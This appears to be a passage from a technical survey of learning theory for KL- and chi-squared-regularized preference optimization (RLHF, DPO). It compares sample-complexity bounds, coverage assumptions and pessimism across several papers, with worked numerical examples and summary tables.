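For reverse KL, f(z) = z log z, where z is a response's probability relative to the reference policy, and the curvature is 1/z. Once a response is 1,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the penalty's slope barely rises as the response becomes even more likely, so an error in its estimated reward does a lot of harm. The bound averages the squared reward error, e², under a policy between the ideal one and the learned one, and nothing limits how often that policy gives responses whose rewards are badly estimated.

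Zhao and colleagues solve this with pessimism, lowering each estimated reward until it is very unlikely to be too high. The learned policy then gives less probability than the ideal one to the responses whose rewards are most underestimated, which are also the ones with the largest errors. The average squared error is therefore highest under the ideal policy, so covering that one policy is enough. Their analysis needs only 1/ε samples with single-policy coverage, whereas earlier analyses needed either 1/ε² samples or all-policy coverage.

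Some dependence on coverage is unavoidable here. Any method needs at least a constant times

C_∞ × (log complexity) × min{ 1/(βε), 1/ε² }

samples on some problem whose ideal policy has a largest density ratio of at most C_∞. In the problem they construct, π_ref gives one of two responses once in C_∞ draws. The other response is worse by just enough that the ideal policy gives each about half the time. The learner has to know the rare response's reward precisely, but only about n/C_∞ of the records concern it. A chi-squared penalty rules out this situation. Its cap of 21 on density ratios at β = 0.05 would let the ideal policy give a one-in-100 response at most 21 percent of the time.

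The two terms in the formula's minimum are equal at ε = β, so the faster rate helps only when the target shortfall ε is smaller than β. At β = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the first term is 2,000 and the second is 10,000, so the penalty gives a fivefold reduction. As β shrinks toward zero, the rate returns to 1/ε².

The upper bound measures coverage relative to the reward class, much as Zhan and colleagues do, while the lower bound uses density ratios. These two measures can be far apart, so a gap remains between what the method needs and what the lower bound proves necessary.

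Zhao and colleagues checked the predictions in small simulations. In a linear bandit with 100 actions and 20 features, they compared three data-generating policies with different coverage. Poorer coverage consistently gave a larger penalized shortfall under KL, while the three curves nearly coincided under chi-squared once the sample was large enough. A test on handwritten digits showed a similar contrast, although the KL gap there also closed with more data. All the experiments plotted the penalized shortfall, so they don't measure how coverage affected true reward.

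### Why true reward still needs coverage

In the two-response example, even a learner with perfect reward estimates would fall 0.47 short of the best true reward under the chi-squared penalty at β = 0.1. More data brings the learned policy closer to the ideal penalized policy, which rarely gives the best response. The theorem needs no coverage assumption because the penalty already rules out badly covered policies.

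A smaller β brings them back. For any comparator with coverage coefficient C, the shortfall in true reward is at most the penalized shortfall plus the comparator's own penalty. Writing m for the average of e² under π_ref,

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ m/2β + β(C − 1)/2.

With the best choice of β, the right side equals √(m(C − 1)). Since m shrinks like 1/n, the number of samples needed to reach a shortfall of ε in true reward is proportional to C/ε², as in the single-policy guarantees for true reward. In the example, m is 0.0025 and the policy that always gives the rare response has C = 100. The bound is 0.4975, and the learned policy's actual shortfall against that comparator is 0.495.

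The penalized guarantee limits how far a policy's true reward can fall below that of π_ref. The penalty is zero for π_ref, so its penalized score equals its true reward. A policy within 0.01 of the ideal penalized score can therefore be at most 0.01 worse than π_ref in true reward. With a chi-squared penalty, this holds without any coverage condition. It rules out training that leaves a model far worse than it started, but the model may still have barely improved.

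### Forward KL

Some developers penalize forward KL deliberately, and others, apparently including Laidlaw and colleagues, do so in effect. Forward KL's function, f(z) = −log z, has curvature 1/z², which falls even faster than reverse KL's, so the result for strongly convex divergences does not apply to it.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, prove that 1/ε samples are still enough with pessimism and single-policy coverage. The earlier proof does not carry over because, under forward KL, the error need not be largest at the ideal policy, even when every estimate is too low. The new proof bounds the shortfall by half of itself plus an error term, then solves for the shortfall.

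Written as averages under π_ref, with z again the ideal policy's density ratio, the three bounds differ mainly in how they weight the squared error:

| Penalty | Bound on the penalized shortfall | Value in the two-response example | Actual shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | average of e² / 2β | 0.0125 | 0.012 |
| Reverse KL, pessimistic | average of z e² / β | 1.5 | 0.086 |
| Forward KL, pessimistic | 2 × average of z² e² / β | 322 | 0.241 |

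The learner's estimates in this example are never too high, so both pessimistic bounds apply. The bounds are in the same order as the three shortfalls, but the last two bounds exceed the whole reward range.

The extra factor of z matters more for forward KL because its penalty does not cap z. If π_ref produced the rare response once in a million draws, the ideal policy would still produce it 80 percent of the time. In the bound for a finite set of prompts and responses, the number of samples grows with the square of C_∞. Nobody knows whether this quadratic growth is necessary, because the matching lower bound uses a uniform π_ref, which covers every response well. As with reverse KL, the rate returns to 1/ε² when the penalty is weak.

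### Using the estimated reward as it is

Reverse KL also has guarantees without pessimism, at a price. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyze a greedy learner, which fits a reward by maximum likelihood and adopts the ideal KL-penalized policy for it. With rewards between 0 and 1, every such policy has density ratios between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β). The data therefore only has to cover π_ref, and the penalty limits how far any candidate policy can stray from it. For Bradley-Terry preferences, the learner reaches a penalized shortfall of ε once the number of pairs is at least

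(6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) × (coverage of π_ref) × log(complexity/δ) / ε.

If the data matches π_ref exactly, the coverage factor is 1. With a log complexity of 100 and a target of 0.1, the formula requires about 120,000 pairs at β = 1 and about 8 × 10¹³ at β = 0.1. The rate in ε is excellent, but the exponential makes the guarantee useless at the penalties developers normally use for DPO.

The exponential also explains why this result is compatible with DPO's failure in Huang and colleagues' four-action problem. DPO is greedy in this sense, and it overoptimizes in that problem when β is below 1/(2 log n). At that threshold, the factor e^(2/β) equals n⁴, so the theorem would require more than n⁴ pairs, but the dataset has only n.

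Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for general preferences, for which Huang and colleagues showed that no single-policy guarantee is possible. The difference again comes from the score. In the impossibility example, the rival is a response that π_ref never gives. A KL penalty rules out that rival by giving it an infinite penalty. This result needs more samples than the earlier one, though, because the sample size now includes a factor of e^(8/β).

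The simulations do not test overoptimization. They used six actions and online data at β = 1, where no response can become more than 2.7 times as likely as under the reference policy. Greedy learning did about as well as methods that add a bonus for uncertain actions, though its cumulative loss was slightly higher.

### DPO with ratings

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the KL-penalized score but favours chi-squared as the training penalty. Its data records which response won and by how much. One of its methods, RDPO, subtracts a multiple of this rating gap inside DPO's loss. Accurate ratings avoid the Bradley-Terry factor of e^(4R).

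Viano and colleagues conclude that KL is strictly worse than chi-squared in the worst case. With KL alone, their bound on the shortfall contains the largest coverage coefficient of any policy in the class. Adding a chi-squared term to training replaces that coefficient with the ideal policy's, provided π_ref generated the data. Both bounds shrink like 1/√n because the proofs do not use the curvature of the score.

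That conclusion compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that KL must do worse. It also applies only to KL without another source of pessimism. The pessimistic method in *Towards a Sharp Analysis* trains with KL alone and still needs only single-policy coverage, because it lowers uncertain rewards directly. The practical choice is therefore between a penalty that supplies the pessimism and a separate uncertainty estimate, which is hard to obtain for a language model.

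Viano and colleagues expect KL to work well if the trained policy stays close to π_ref, where the two penalties are nearly equal. With only two possible responses, raising the probability of one from 50 to 60 percent gives a penalty of 0.020 under either divergence. Raising it from 1 to 60 percent gives a penalty of 2.1 under reverse KL and 17.6 under chi-squared.

They also found that the chi-squared term can make training numerically unstable. Huang and colleagues and the RSPO paper report the same problem. RDPO with KL alone beat other DPO variants in three of six comparisons on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. The KL theorem requires implicit reward differences to stay within the reward range. Adding a penalty to encourage this improved RDPO's results for two of the models, so this requirement was useful in practice even though the bound itself favours chi-squared.

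### The results side by side

All of these theorems assume realizability. "Ideal policy" means the best policy under the score in that row.

| Result | Training penalty | Score | Coverage needed | Pessimism needed | Samples grow as | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (χPO) | KL plus chi-squared | True reward | Comparator | Yes, from the penalty | 1/ε² | Bradley-Terry; data from π_ref |
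| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Reverse KL | Reward minus reverse KL | Ideal policy | Yes, from lowered rewards | 1/ε | Data from π_ref; small ε |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Chi-squared and other strongly convex divergences | Reward minus the same penalty | None | No | 1/ε | Data from π_ref; small ε |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | Forward KL | Reward minus forward KL | Ideal policy | Yes, from lowered rewards | 1/ε | Data from π_ref, which gives every response some probability; small ε |
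| Wu and colleagues | Reverse KL | Reward minus reverse KL | π_ref | No | 1/ε, times e^(2/β) | Bradley-Terry |
| Viano and colleagues | Reverse KL | Reward minus reverse KL | Every policy in the class | No | 1/ε² | Rating gaps |
| Viano and colleagues | KL plus chi-squared | Reward minus reverse KL | Ideal policy | Yes, from the penalty | 1/ε² | Rating gaps; data from π_ref |

The 2025 and 2026 papers by Zhao and colleagues mainly study a learner that observes a noisy reward for each response. The 2025 paper extends its results to Bradley-Terry comparisons.

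The rows can't be used to rank the penalties, because each penalized score has its own ideal policy. A shortfall of 0.01 under chi-squared and a shortfall of 0.05 under reverse KL are measured against different ideal policies, so the policy with the smaller shortfall may have the lower true reward.

### Which score a gold-reward curve records

A gold-reward curve plots the gold reward with no penalty subtracted, which corresponds to the first row of the table and to the theorems for best-of-N. The penalized theorems concern a different curve, the gold reward minus β times the divergence, which can be plotted from the same data.

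Gold reward and the penalized score can move in opposite directions. Suppose gold reward rises by 0.3 as the KL divergence grows from 10 to 20 nats. With β = 0.05, the penalty rises by 0.5, so the penalized score falls by 0.2 even though there has been no overoptimization. The penalized score falls whenever gold reward gains less than β per nat.

The choice of score can also change which method scores higher. In the four-action problem with ten preference pairs, when a fair coin breaks the tie between the two unseen actions, DPO has a higher average true reward than χPO at β = 0.2 (0.49 against 0.43). After subtracting 0.2 times the reverse KL, DPO averages 0.26 and χPO 0.39. DPO's average is now below the reference policy's 0.30, even though DPO uses this penalty. When the coin picks the wrong action, DPO loses true reward and the KL penalty still lowers its score.

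Comparing policies at the same KL divergence removes this particular disagreement, because the penalties are equal and the ranking depends only on gold reward. A chi-squared score can still rank the policies differently, since two policies with the same KL divergence can have very different coverage coefficients.
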